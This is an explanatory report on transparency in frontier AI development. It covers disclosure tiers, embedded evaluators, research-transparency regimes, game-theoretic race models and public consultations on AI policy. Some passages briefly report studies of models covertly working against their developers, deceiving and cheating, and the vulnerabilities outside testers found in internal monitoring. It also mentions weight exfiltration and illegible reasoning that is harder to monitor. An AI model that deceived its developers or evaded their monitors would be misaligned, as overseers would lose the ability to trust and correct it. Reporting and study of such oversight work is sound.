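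The fourth and fifth questions in the table probably matter most for safety, and answering them requires much closer access. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists, among the assessments METR offers, a study of how far AI automation is speeding up capability growth inside a developer. METR has already reviewed what Anthropic published about this risk in February 2026. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had access to five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

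### Tiers of disclosure and the temptation not to look

In June 2025, METR published "What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?" According to PulseAugur's summary, *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR wants developers to share more about their training processes and internal capabilities, even for models they have not deployed. Where publication would be too risky or costly, developers could share the information with government bodies or outside researchers, or through trusted intermediaries.

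For the model that automates research, the public might get the notice and a summary of the safety case. Outside researchers might get the test results, and a government agency might learn how many copies of the model are working on its successor. Rivals would most like to see the training records, so an intermediary could read them and publish only its conclusions.

The industry has a similar scheme for biology, where some test results could help someone build a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* puts research questions, general methods and most headline findings in a public tier, and detailed methods and full threat models in a tier for trusted networks. The right tier can depend on the result, because a headline finding that confirms a specific new threat may be too sensitive to publish.

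METR acknowledges that disclosure duties may lead developers to avoid discovering risks. If finding a dangerous capability brings bad publicity and calls for regulation, the easiest way to avoid both is not to test for it. A developer can also run the test late, on an early version of the model, or without the tools and prompting that would bring out the model's full ability, and then truthfully report that it found nothing. METR also names leaks of competitive information as a drawback, but these are easier to manage by limiting who receives the details.

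A rule could reduce the temptation by setting a timetable for tests and making developers publish which tests they did not run. It would work better if someone other than the developer chose the tests and could see how staff carried them out.

### Evaluators with a desk at the company

Embedded evaluators are independent assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer. On September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them as the first of three steps towards pacing. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Brittney Ball (2026) reads this line as an admission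 that a long report may not be complete.

Amodei compares Anthropic's embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison makes the AI arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank supervisors act for a regulator with legal powers, while Anthropic chose its evaluators and invited them in. Amodei has since proposed closing some of this gap by including embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

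Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access on the same day as Amodei. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter on what such promises should mean. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for access equal to that of senior staff who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with employees. Evaluators should control what they write, and their pay must not depend on their findings. Companies should let them speak directly to the board and should not retaliate against them for unflattering conclusions.

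Both companies have started, on different terms. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot involving four organisations.

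| Evaluator at OpenAI | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Access for one selected run; a second study, of monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
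| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its access as "scoped", meaning the agreement limits what the team can see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of one set of tests, which OpenAI runs after a model's main training. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

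Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners and the questions they will study, but agrees that the pilot falls short. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and did not mention Altman's pledge. In that accord, companies promised only to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, which is much easier than giving outsiders an employee's access. OpenAI calls the pilot a first phase, so it may still widen access.

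### What the evaluators may publish

The public benefits from embedded evaluators only if the evaluators can report what they find. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments at Anthropic. Anthropic says it can't release all the underlying evidence, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to read this material and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

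Apollo Research has explained the terms of its work with OpenAI in more detail, as quoted by Mowshowitz. It will publish two reports that cover its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence that supports a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

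The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo can't publish what it learns in discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning, and no document recorded it, OpenAI could keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions, but readers wouldn't learn what the engineer had said.

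Evaluators with inside access have published unwelcome findings before. METR sent one employee to test Anthropic's internal monitoring for three weeks and reported several new vulnerabilities in March 2026. It reported more after a similar exercise at OpenAI in October.

In an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who led METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, describes how secrecy hampered the work. METR had to justify in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant to misalignment. It could ask narrow questions, such as whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, but not open ones, such as how the company trained its models. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. A friend of Cotra's compared the method to checking a building's security by asking the owner, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" For months, only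 a small group at METR could discuss all the evidence. When the group could finally talk to other experts, those experts raised considerations it had missed.

Embedded access should help, because evaluators can check some things for themselves. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators have too little access or funding, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. The public would also still need prompt notice, because the assessments that evaluators plan to publish may come months after a model crosses a threshold. A rule could let embedded evaluators confirm that a model had crossed the threshold and publish that single fact immediately.

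### Opening the research itself

By 2026, Kokotajlo was running a research group called the AI Futures Project and had come to favour much more openness than a notice. The group's AI 2040 scenario, published in July 2026, includes a proposal called Plan A, under which the United States and China would regulate frontier AI jointly. Each country would have to see enough of the other's work to check that it was keeping the agreement, and the group compares four ways to arrange this.

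| Regime | Who sees the research | New frontier training | Guess at the share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone sees nearly all code, experiments and documents; weights and some data stay secret | Allowed | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | US and Chinese auditors; the public may get redacted reports | Allowed | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Auditors and researchers, who must stay on a sealed site | Allowed | About 14% |
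| Halt to large-scale research | Inspectors check computing facilities | Banned | None, as there are no new algorithms |

The percentages are guesses, which the AI Futures Project calls very rough. It says its members are not security experts and invites people who are to make their own forecasts. The order is more believable than the exact numbers. Filtered transparency leaks a lot because researchers can remember ideas even if they can't take files home. Total transparency falls short of 100 per cent partly because some progress comes from better training data, which can stay secret. If the guesses are about right, moving from filtered to total transparency would reveal only another fifth of algorithmic progress, since almost half would leak under filtered transparency anyway.

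The group prefers total research transparency. Companies would still own their data centres, but anyone could buy computing time there, run experiments on unfinished models and request records of other people's work. The system would publish all outgoing data and cap it at about one megabyte per second to make stealing the weights harder. The cap would not be enough by itself, because a thief could still copy out a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, in less than 12 days. The scheme therefore also depends on people noticing suspicious traffic in the public record.

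The case against secret development is broader here than in the 2024 proposal. When only a company and a few officials can see a model, the officials must rely for technical advice on the company's staff, who have a stake in the answer. Outside scientists can't find errors in a safety case whose evidence is hidden. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company has trained a model to serve the company's interests, or a government's, while appearing to serve its users. With public records, courts and legislators could also judge whether a regulator was treating a company fairly.

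Besides affecting competition, openness could leak algorithms that would help secret projects that ignore the agreement. The AI Futures Project accepts this because it fears bad regulation more, and it would try to limit the damage by slowing the discovery of new algorithms. Leading companies and much of the US government would probably object to this openness. Cotra finds the idea attractive but thinks it would be very hard to achieve, because companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system built on outside auditing, though she thinks anything less than total transparency would make it harder to know whether AI systems deserve trust.

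The AI Futures Project also admits that total transparency may encourage "safety theater". A company that can't hide its results has a reason to avoid research that might embarrass it, such as tests for misbehaviour, and to favour work that makes it look safe. Under filtered transparency, only auditors and some other companies would see the embarrassing results. METR has the same worry about disclosure duties, but the problem is stronger under total transparency. Total transparency also offers a partial remedy, because outsiders could run the neglected tests if they could afford the computing time.

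## How knowing rivals' progress changes a race

A developer that announces a new capability informs its rivals as well as the public. The rivals may respond by working faster and spending less time on safety, so a disclosure rule meant to make AI development safer could make it more dangerous. Researchers who have studied this possibility with mathematical models of races disagree about the effect of openness, mostly because they make different assumptions about how close the rivals are and what they can do with the news.

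### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c (its skill and resources) and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

Only the winner's safety matters. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the teams dislike losing. If e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

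The last symbol, µ, is the highest possible capability. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. When µ is large, teams' capabilities usually differ so much that cutting safety gains them little, but when µ is small, it can easily decide the race.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the reasoning is short. Let D be the leader's advantage in capability and s the leader's safety level. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − D. It compares two payoffs:

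- If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which gives the follower (1 − e)s.
- If it overtakes, its own AI works with probability just below s − D, which is also its payoff.

A rival gains nothing by overtaking the leader if s − D is no more than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it chooses s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. This is the formula in the paper.

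Suppose the lead is D = 0.2 and e = 0.5. The leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to the follower and losing only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it would overtake. With the same lead and e = 1, the leader's safety level drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. The leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken only if its lead is at least e.

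### Whether ignorance is safer

The paper also considers teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. These teams all choose the same safety level, s = µ/(en), capped at 1. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount x raises its chance of winning by x/µ, and each extra win is worth es to it. But the cut also adds x to the risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when es/µ = 1/n, which gives the formula.

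If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Weak teams then take the biggest risks, while strong teams expect to win without taking them.

For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| µ | e | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
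| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

According to the paper's abstract, danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. The formulas support only part of this. Complete ignorance is always safest, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead has little reason to take risks. But learning about rivals doubles the risk in the bottom row and reduces it in the top row. Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledge in the body of the paper that openness can be safer when µ and e are both low.

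When teams know only their own capabilities, a reckless winner must be a weak team, which means every other team must be weak too. When teams know everyone's capabilities, danger requires only that the top two be close. As µ grows, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close, so openness is more dangerous.

Complete ignorance is not a realistic policy, since no rule could keep a company like OpenAI from knowing what its own models can do. In 2013, Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI research was close to this state, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which methods would work. Companies now test their models constantly, so the practical choice is between the last two columns.

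The number of competitors also matters. With µ = 1, e = 0.5 and full information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 per cent, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival.

### How far the model fits frontier AI

The model has a single winner, but several companies sell frontier models at the same time, and a company that falls behind can catch up with its next release. If second place is still profitable, e is lower and the leader can be safer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) varies the single-winner assumption for countries. It makes the winner uncertain, lets each country choose a moratorium instead of racing, and lets the size of the winner's advantage vary. It argues that self-interest could lead countries to choose the moratorium.

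Armstrong and his co-authors also assume that each team's capability is fixed from the start, so news about a rival can change only how careful a team is. A real company can respond by buying computing power, moving researchers to a new project or copying the rival's method. These responses could narrow the gap between teams and make the race more dangerous than the model suggests.

The model also has no regulator. Suppose the law sets a minimum safety level of 0.5 and a regulator enforces it. In the example above, the follower can no longer go below 0.5, so a leader 0.2 ahead can win with a safety level of 0.7. The chance of disaster falls from 60 per cent to 30 per cent, and stays there even if e = 1. The regulator would need accurate information about safety work inside both companies, but the companies could provide it in confidence.

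Finally, the teams in the model can't make agreements. Armstrong and his co-authors think friendlier teams could agree to be more careful than the equilibrium predicts, but they warn that secrecy can hinder this by making trust harder to build.

### When luck matters as well as skill

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a model of two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. A state whose score is ahead by k wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where m is how "decisive" the race is. With a lead of 0.2, a state's chance of winning is 50 per cent when m = 0, 73 per cent when m = 5 and 88 per cent when m = 10. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of the 2013 model.

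They first find that decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety is more likely to change who wins. They prove this for cases where states know neither side's capabilities and where each state knows only its own, except when the risk is already zero. For cases where states know both sides' capabilities, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than one settled almost entirely by luck.

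Their second finding is that openness can reduce or increase the danger, because states may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety to win. Openness is more dangerous than private knowledge only if the race is highly decisive, enmity is high and capability matters enough to the result. In less decisive races, openness is safer. In one simulation, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the ranking switches at about m = 6. The difference may be small, however. For the same values of µ and enmity, the 2013 formulas, which describe the most decisive race possible, put the risk at about 49 per cent under both openness and private knowledge.

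In the model, the loser's carelessness can also contribute to a disaster, as it would if both states ran dangerous tests. States then invest less in safety, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but the benefit depends partly on its rival. This result is derived exactly for states that know neither their own capability nor their rival's, and is based on simulations for states that know both.

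Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate the two effects of openness with Cold War examples. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, when the two countries were close in the space race, and the United States sped up and launched its own satellite four months later. In the missile race, the Soviet Union exaggerated its progress but kept the facts secret. The United States believed it was far behind and built quickly. In 1961, it learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles to its own 40.

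The missile example is weaker than it looks. The United States built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, most of them after learning that it was ahead, so fear of being behind can't be the main explanation for the buildup. Both examples also show countries speeding up, which is not direct evidence that they cut safety.

The policy advice is to be open early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and more cautious later. Emery-Xu and his co-authors suggest that states that expect rapid progress probably also see the race as decisive. By that measure, the frontier AI race has become more decisive since they wrote, which weakens the case for telling rivals everything.

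### What a warning gives away

A rival can learn from an announcement that contains no technical details. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found evidence of a dangerous capability and can warn the people who would defend against it. The warning proves only that the danger exists. But advanced projects produce such findings more often than less advanced ones, so a rival infers that the laboratory is probably ahead and may speed up to catch up.

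The laboratories with the most valuable leads lose most when a rival speeds up, so they stay silent about dangerous findings more often. In Ding's numerical example, 18 per cent of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish a warning, compared with 28 per cent of the others. A rival speeds up after 61 per cent of public warnings, but that share falls to 8 per cent if laboratories can also warn defenders confidentially. Ding chose these numbers to illustrate the model, so they are not estimates for real companies.

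Two recent events make the idea plausible. OpenAI reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools. The first case is better evidence because OpenAI linked its effort to the rumours. The cybersecurity programme had been running since February, and Ding notes that it's impossible to tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

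Ding doesn't conclude that laboratories should stop giving warnings. If a laboratory's only reason to warn others is to prevent an accident that would also hurt itself, it will give the warning only when the benefit outweighs the danger from a faster rival. Voluntary warnings therefore reduce overall risk. Payments or good publicity can change this by encouraging warnings that do more to speed up rivals than to prevent accidents.

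If the law required laboratories to announce major progress, rivals would see reports that the most advanced laboratories withhold when disclosure is voluntary. Each report would therefore be stronger evidence of progress. Under the conditions in which the rival in Ding's analysis speeds up after some voluntary warnings, it would speed up after every compulsory one. If the leader is too far ahead to catch, however, the news can discourage the rival and slow it down.

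### The fact of progress and the method behind it

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argues that the effect of openness depends on what a developer shares. He thinks sharing safety techniques is clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal much else. He also generally favors openness about goals and governance, because rivals who expect to benefit from a developer's success have less reason to cut corners.

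He is more worried about sharing scientific results and source code, because this helps followers catch up. Suppose a leading developer needs six months to add safety controls to a finished system. If others are only weeks behind, it can't pause that long, or accept a safety measure that makes its AI run a hundred times slower, without losing its lead.

Openness about AI capabilities helps society prepare and governments step in, but it may also intensify the race. Bostrom mentions that this information could be shared only with selected audiences, but some people would object that the public should have a say in decisions this important.

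A developer that announces it has reached a capability reveals D, the size of its lead, whereas publishing the method reduces D. If the lead in the earlier example falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and e stays at 0.5, the leader's safety level, D/e, falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 per cent. But sharing the method may also lower e by making losing less painful. If e falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the chance of disaster returns to 60 per cent. Sharing makes this race safer only if it reduces e by a larger proportion than D.

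A promise to share has this effect only if rivals believe it. Bostrom points out that a developer could be open while its research is far from dangerous and become secretive later. This would avoid helping rivals at the critical time, but rivals who expected the change would have no reason to relax.

### Making secret advances less valuable

Some proposals from 2026 would use openness to reduce the pressure to race. If every rival can see or use an advance, the company that makes it gains little advantage, so it has less reason to rush. The AI Futures Project makes this argument for its proposed regime of total research transparency. Its example is AI systems that reason in a form people can't read, which might be more capable but would be harder to monitor. A company that can see that no rival is developing such a system has less reason to develop one itself, and if it did, its rivals could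 copy the result.

A more limited rule would require developers to share finished models but let them keep their methods secret. Once a company started using a model internally, it would have to offer that model to researchers at rival companies. Patel's proposal to give the public access to new models before developers use them to build better ones would have a similar effect.

The argument relies on free-riding, which means benefiting from what others have paid for. Suppose one company makes the best coding models and another has the best biological data. Under the sharing rule, the second company can use the first's coding model to build a better biology model, but the first gets no access to the second's data. Each company would therefore prefer to spend its own money on things it can keep to itself and let others pay for the models that speed up AI research.

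Whether this slows progress depends on how much of a model's value comes from secrecy. Say a coding model costs $1 billion to build, earns $700 million from customers and gives its maker a research advantage worth $600 million. The company makes $300 million if it doesn't share the model. If sharing wipes out the research advantage, the company would lose $300 million, so it wouldn't build the model. But if customers would pay $1.2 billion, it would build the model either way. Coding models are a large source of revenue for AI companies, so a sharing rule might slow them down much less than its supporters hope.

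Sharing could speed up AI development at first, because weaker companies would get better research tools. More companies would then be near the frontier, which would make an agreement to slow down harder to reach. Companies could also evade a sharing rule by giving rivals a weakened version of the model or charging an absurd price. To detect a weakened version, a regulator would need to know which model the company's own staff were using. If the rule covered only American companies, Chinese ones could keep automating their own research and use the time to catch up.

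Economic research doesn't settle whether compulsory sharing would reduce investment. Bostrom explains that companies may spend less on new ideas if competitors can use them freely. But they also do research to keep up with the field, to attract talented staff and to profit from the short time before others can copy them. An idea can also raise the value of something its inventor already owns. For example, a company with unusually many AI chips might gain more than its rivals from a training method that everyone can use. Sharing also reduces duplicated work, which would speed up progress.

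### Checking that a rival has slowed down

Visible progress can also help companies keep an agreement, even if they share no methods. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Each chooses a speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Pacing means both firms advance at speed g.

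The threat that one firm will race if the other speeds up can hold this arrangement together, but the threat is weak if a firm can hide its progress. Suppose rivals see a new model only after a delay L. A firm that races at full speed during that time gains a lead of L(1 − g) before anyone responds, where g is its rivals' speed as a fraction of full speed. If rivals doing safety research advance at half speed, six weeks of secrecy gives the firm a lead equal to three weeks of full-speed work.

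The importance of the delay depends on the level of danger. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. In the simplest case, the risk of disaster per unit of time is a constant λ whenever AI is ahead of safety:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing, however short the delay.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough.
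- If λ is at least (1 − g)α, they can sustain it with any delay.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Even where pacing is possible, both firms racing is also an equilibrium, so visibility allows restraint but doesn't guarantee it.

In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that must decide when to stop. When the risk is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If they can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will stop first.

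These results differ from those of Armstrong and his co-authors because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep to a slower pace for as long as they see their rival doing the same. In the 2013 Armstrong model, a team that learns its rival is close can only respond by cutting its own safety.

To follow a rival's progress, a firm needs to know how capable the rival's models are, but not how the rival built them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could provide this information. The evaluators would have to report quickly and have access to every serious competitor. If only American companies revealed their progress, a Chinese developer would know when to speed up, and the Americans could not tell whether it had.

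## Government consultations and written comments

Governments most often collect the public's views through an open consultation, in which anyone may send written comments. Officials publish a question or a draft, people reply by web form or email before a deadline, and officials then sort the replies by theme and issue a response. Officials keep control throughout because they choose the questions, group the replies and write the summary that ministers and journalists will read. The response is often the weakest part, because a government can list people's concerns in a "what we heard" report without explaining whether any of them changed its plans.

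### Comments that an agency must answer

US law has a stricter procedure, called notice and comment, for binding rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency must usually publish a proposed rule, accept written comments and explain its final decision. Courts require the agency to respond to significant comments, roughly those that would give it a reason to change the rule if they were correct. People harmed by the rule can sue, and a court can strike it down if the agency ignored a significant comment. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air-pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer commenters who asked whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out.

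Suppose an agency proposed that developers must announce a model once they have used it internally for 30 days, and one commenter pointed out that a company could restart the 30-day count by renaming the model. The agency would have to close the loophole or explain why it didn't matter. Its duty would be the same if 50,000 people had made the comment, because the law gives no weight to the number of people who raise a point.

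The procedure is slow. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes how an agency recently spent three years changing one number, the national limit on fine-particle pollution. The agency processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation.

Notice and comment has also played little part in governing frontier AI so far. The Commerce Department used it in September 2024, when it proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. The Administrative Procedure Act, which sets the notice-and-comment requirement, doesn't bind the president, so Trump could issue his June 2026 order on testing frontier models without inviting comments. The act also doesn't apply to a company's decision to train or release a model.

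Governments more often seek comments on AI through requests for information or similar general consultations than through notice and comment. Submitting a comment is much the same in both, but in a general consultation the government doesn't have to respond, and commenters usually can't go to court if it ignores them.

### Five consultations on AI

| Consultation | Length | Written input | Visible effect |
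|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | 37 days | 10,068 responses | Plan matched many organisations' requests but left out individuals' main concern |
| Canada's national sprint, 2025 | 30 days | More than 11,300 respondents | Hard to trace |
| EU Code of Practice, 2024–25 | Nine months, with three drafts before the final text | Comments from nearly 1,000 participants | Text changed between drafts |
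| UK copyright and AI, 2024–25 | 10 weeks | 11,520 responses | Government dropped its preferred option |
| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | Six months of meetings and submissions | More than 1,500 submissions | Broad themes in a non-binding summary |

Only the EU process dealt mainly with the duties of companies that develop advanced models. The American and Canadian consultations were largely about how to adopt AI and profit from it.

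The US request invited ideas for sustaining American "AI dominance" and avoiding burdensome rules, goals that Trump had already set by executive order. NITRD, a federal office that coordinates research on information technology, posted the responses after removing duplicates and irrelevant submissions. The White House (2025) said the huge number of responses reflected Americans' deep interest in AI.

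*AI in every home*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, compares the comments with the plan that followed in July 2025. It attributes about 755 comments to organisations and academics and more than 9,000 to individuals. The plan included several of the organisations' requests, such as AI education, more energy for data centres and cooperation between government and industry. It left out privacy legislation and limits on high-risk uses, which many organisations wanted. Nearly all the individuals were worried about AI companies infringing copyright, but the plan did not mention copyright. It gave high priority to fighting "woke AI", which few organisations had raised.

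The overlap with organisations' requests is weak evidence of influence, because the administration might have chosen data centres and energy anyway. The omission of copyright is more informative. Officials could leave out an objection that thousands of people had made, whereas notice and comment would have required them to give a reason for rejecting it.

### Canada's sprint and its rival

Canada's government held a public consultation on AI from October 1 to 31, 2025, with 26 questions, and also appointed a task force of 28 experts. One question was about what support would make Canadian AI companies "own the podium". Three were about safety and public trust, and none was about how fast anyone should develop more capable systems.

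*Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by Canada's industry department, ISED, describes the consultation on the strategy as the largest public consultation in the department's history. Individuals made up 83 per cent of respondents. Few gave personal details, and those who did differed from the general population. Of those who answered the question about age, 5 per cent were 65 or older, compared with about a fifth of all Canadians. Of the 1,860 who named the sector they worked in, 35 per cent chose information technology.

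More than 160 civil-society organisations and experts signed an open letter that month objecting to the short deadline, the task force's bias towards industry and questions that put economic benefits ahead of harms, according to ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* (2026). Their alternative consultation opened in January 2026 with background material and a guide for running local discussions. It asked both whether and how Canada should adopt AI.

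Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* reported that the organisers of the People's Consultation sent its 65 submissions to ministers on March 30. Twelve came from local group discussions, so more than 65 people took part, but still far fewer than the government's total. In the organisers' covering letter, which Marita (2026) forwarded to a mailing list, Cynthia Khoo of the research group Citizen Lab explained that these participants had stayed out of the October sprint partly in protest and partly because they lacked the capacity to respond. Their absence probably made the official results look more favourable to AI.

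The government published its strategy on June 4, about nine weeks after receiving the rival submissions. Torys' *AI for All* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the strategy as a synthesis of the official responses, and the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026) promises new legislation over five years. Respondents had called for strict regulation with penalties, but CFA's *Ottawa's AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* notes that the strategy added no detail on laws to prevent harm from AI.

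### Drafting the EU code with the companies it covers

Europeans had more to comment on because they saw successive drafts of the EU's Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, participants joined one of four working groups, each led by independent experts, and could comment in meetings or in writing within two weeks. Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts, on the grounds that the code was mainly addressed to them. The Commission received the final text in July 2025, two months later than planned. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits 13 experts with writing it.

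The separate workshops caused the main dispute. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, found that civil-society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft, when organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. In the large meetings, participants had to submit questions in advance and vote on them. They couldn't unmute themselves and could react to other speakers only with emojis. One participant asked for a list of the others but didn't get it, so she wrote down names from the screen to find allies.

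Both organisations campaign against corporate lobbying, but anyone can check one of the changes they report against the drafts. Google and Microsoft had argued, in identical wording, that developers should not always have to assess the risk of "large-scale, illegal discrimination". The third draft moved this risk from the compulsory list to an optional one. The timing doesn't prove that lobbying caused the change, since the experts may have found the argument convincing. Euronews (2025) also reported that the US government had sent the Commission a letter opposing the code.

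Developers could also threaten not to sign the voluntary code, as Meta did, and a fairer meeting format would not have removed this advantage. The code would have been almost useless if the large developers had all stayed away, but it could go ahead if a human-rights group walked out.

The way the Commission ran the process can reasonably be defended, since only developers know some of the technical facts and the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some groups praised the openness of the process but found it too fast and technical to follow easily. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, industry thought the result too restrictive and civil society thought it too deferential to industry, but complaints from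 both sides don't show that the two had equal influence. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argued that a few leading American companies were getting privileged access in the last weeks, when other participants could no longer see changes to the text.

### Submissions to the United Nations

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a forum where governments and others discuss AI. Its two co-chairs requested written input in a letter of March 18, before the first session in July 2026. South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) responds to that letter. IT-Online reports more than 1,500 submissions. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* calls it striking that over half came from Asia and Africa, with civil society the largest group. That is a wider spread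 than in most AI consultations, though more than three-quarters of the world's people live on those two continents.

*Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), shows that the consultation form limited answers to 300 words and required respondents to choose up to four priorities from seven themes fixed by the General Assembly. CFG objected that the themes cover what AI does to people now and leave out commitments that future generations could not reverse. It asked for a public register of every promise made at the Dialogue. Davies, in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, proposed a permanent "Citizens' Track" to bring the results of public discussions around the world into later sessions. The organisers had published a draft agenda before he answered their question about the meeting's structure,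 so he suggested only changes that would fit within it.

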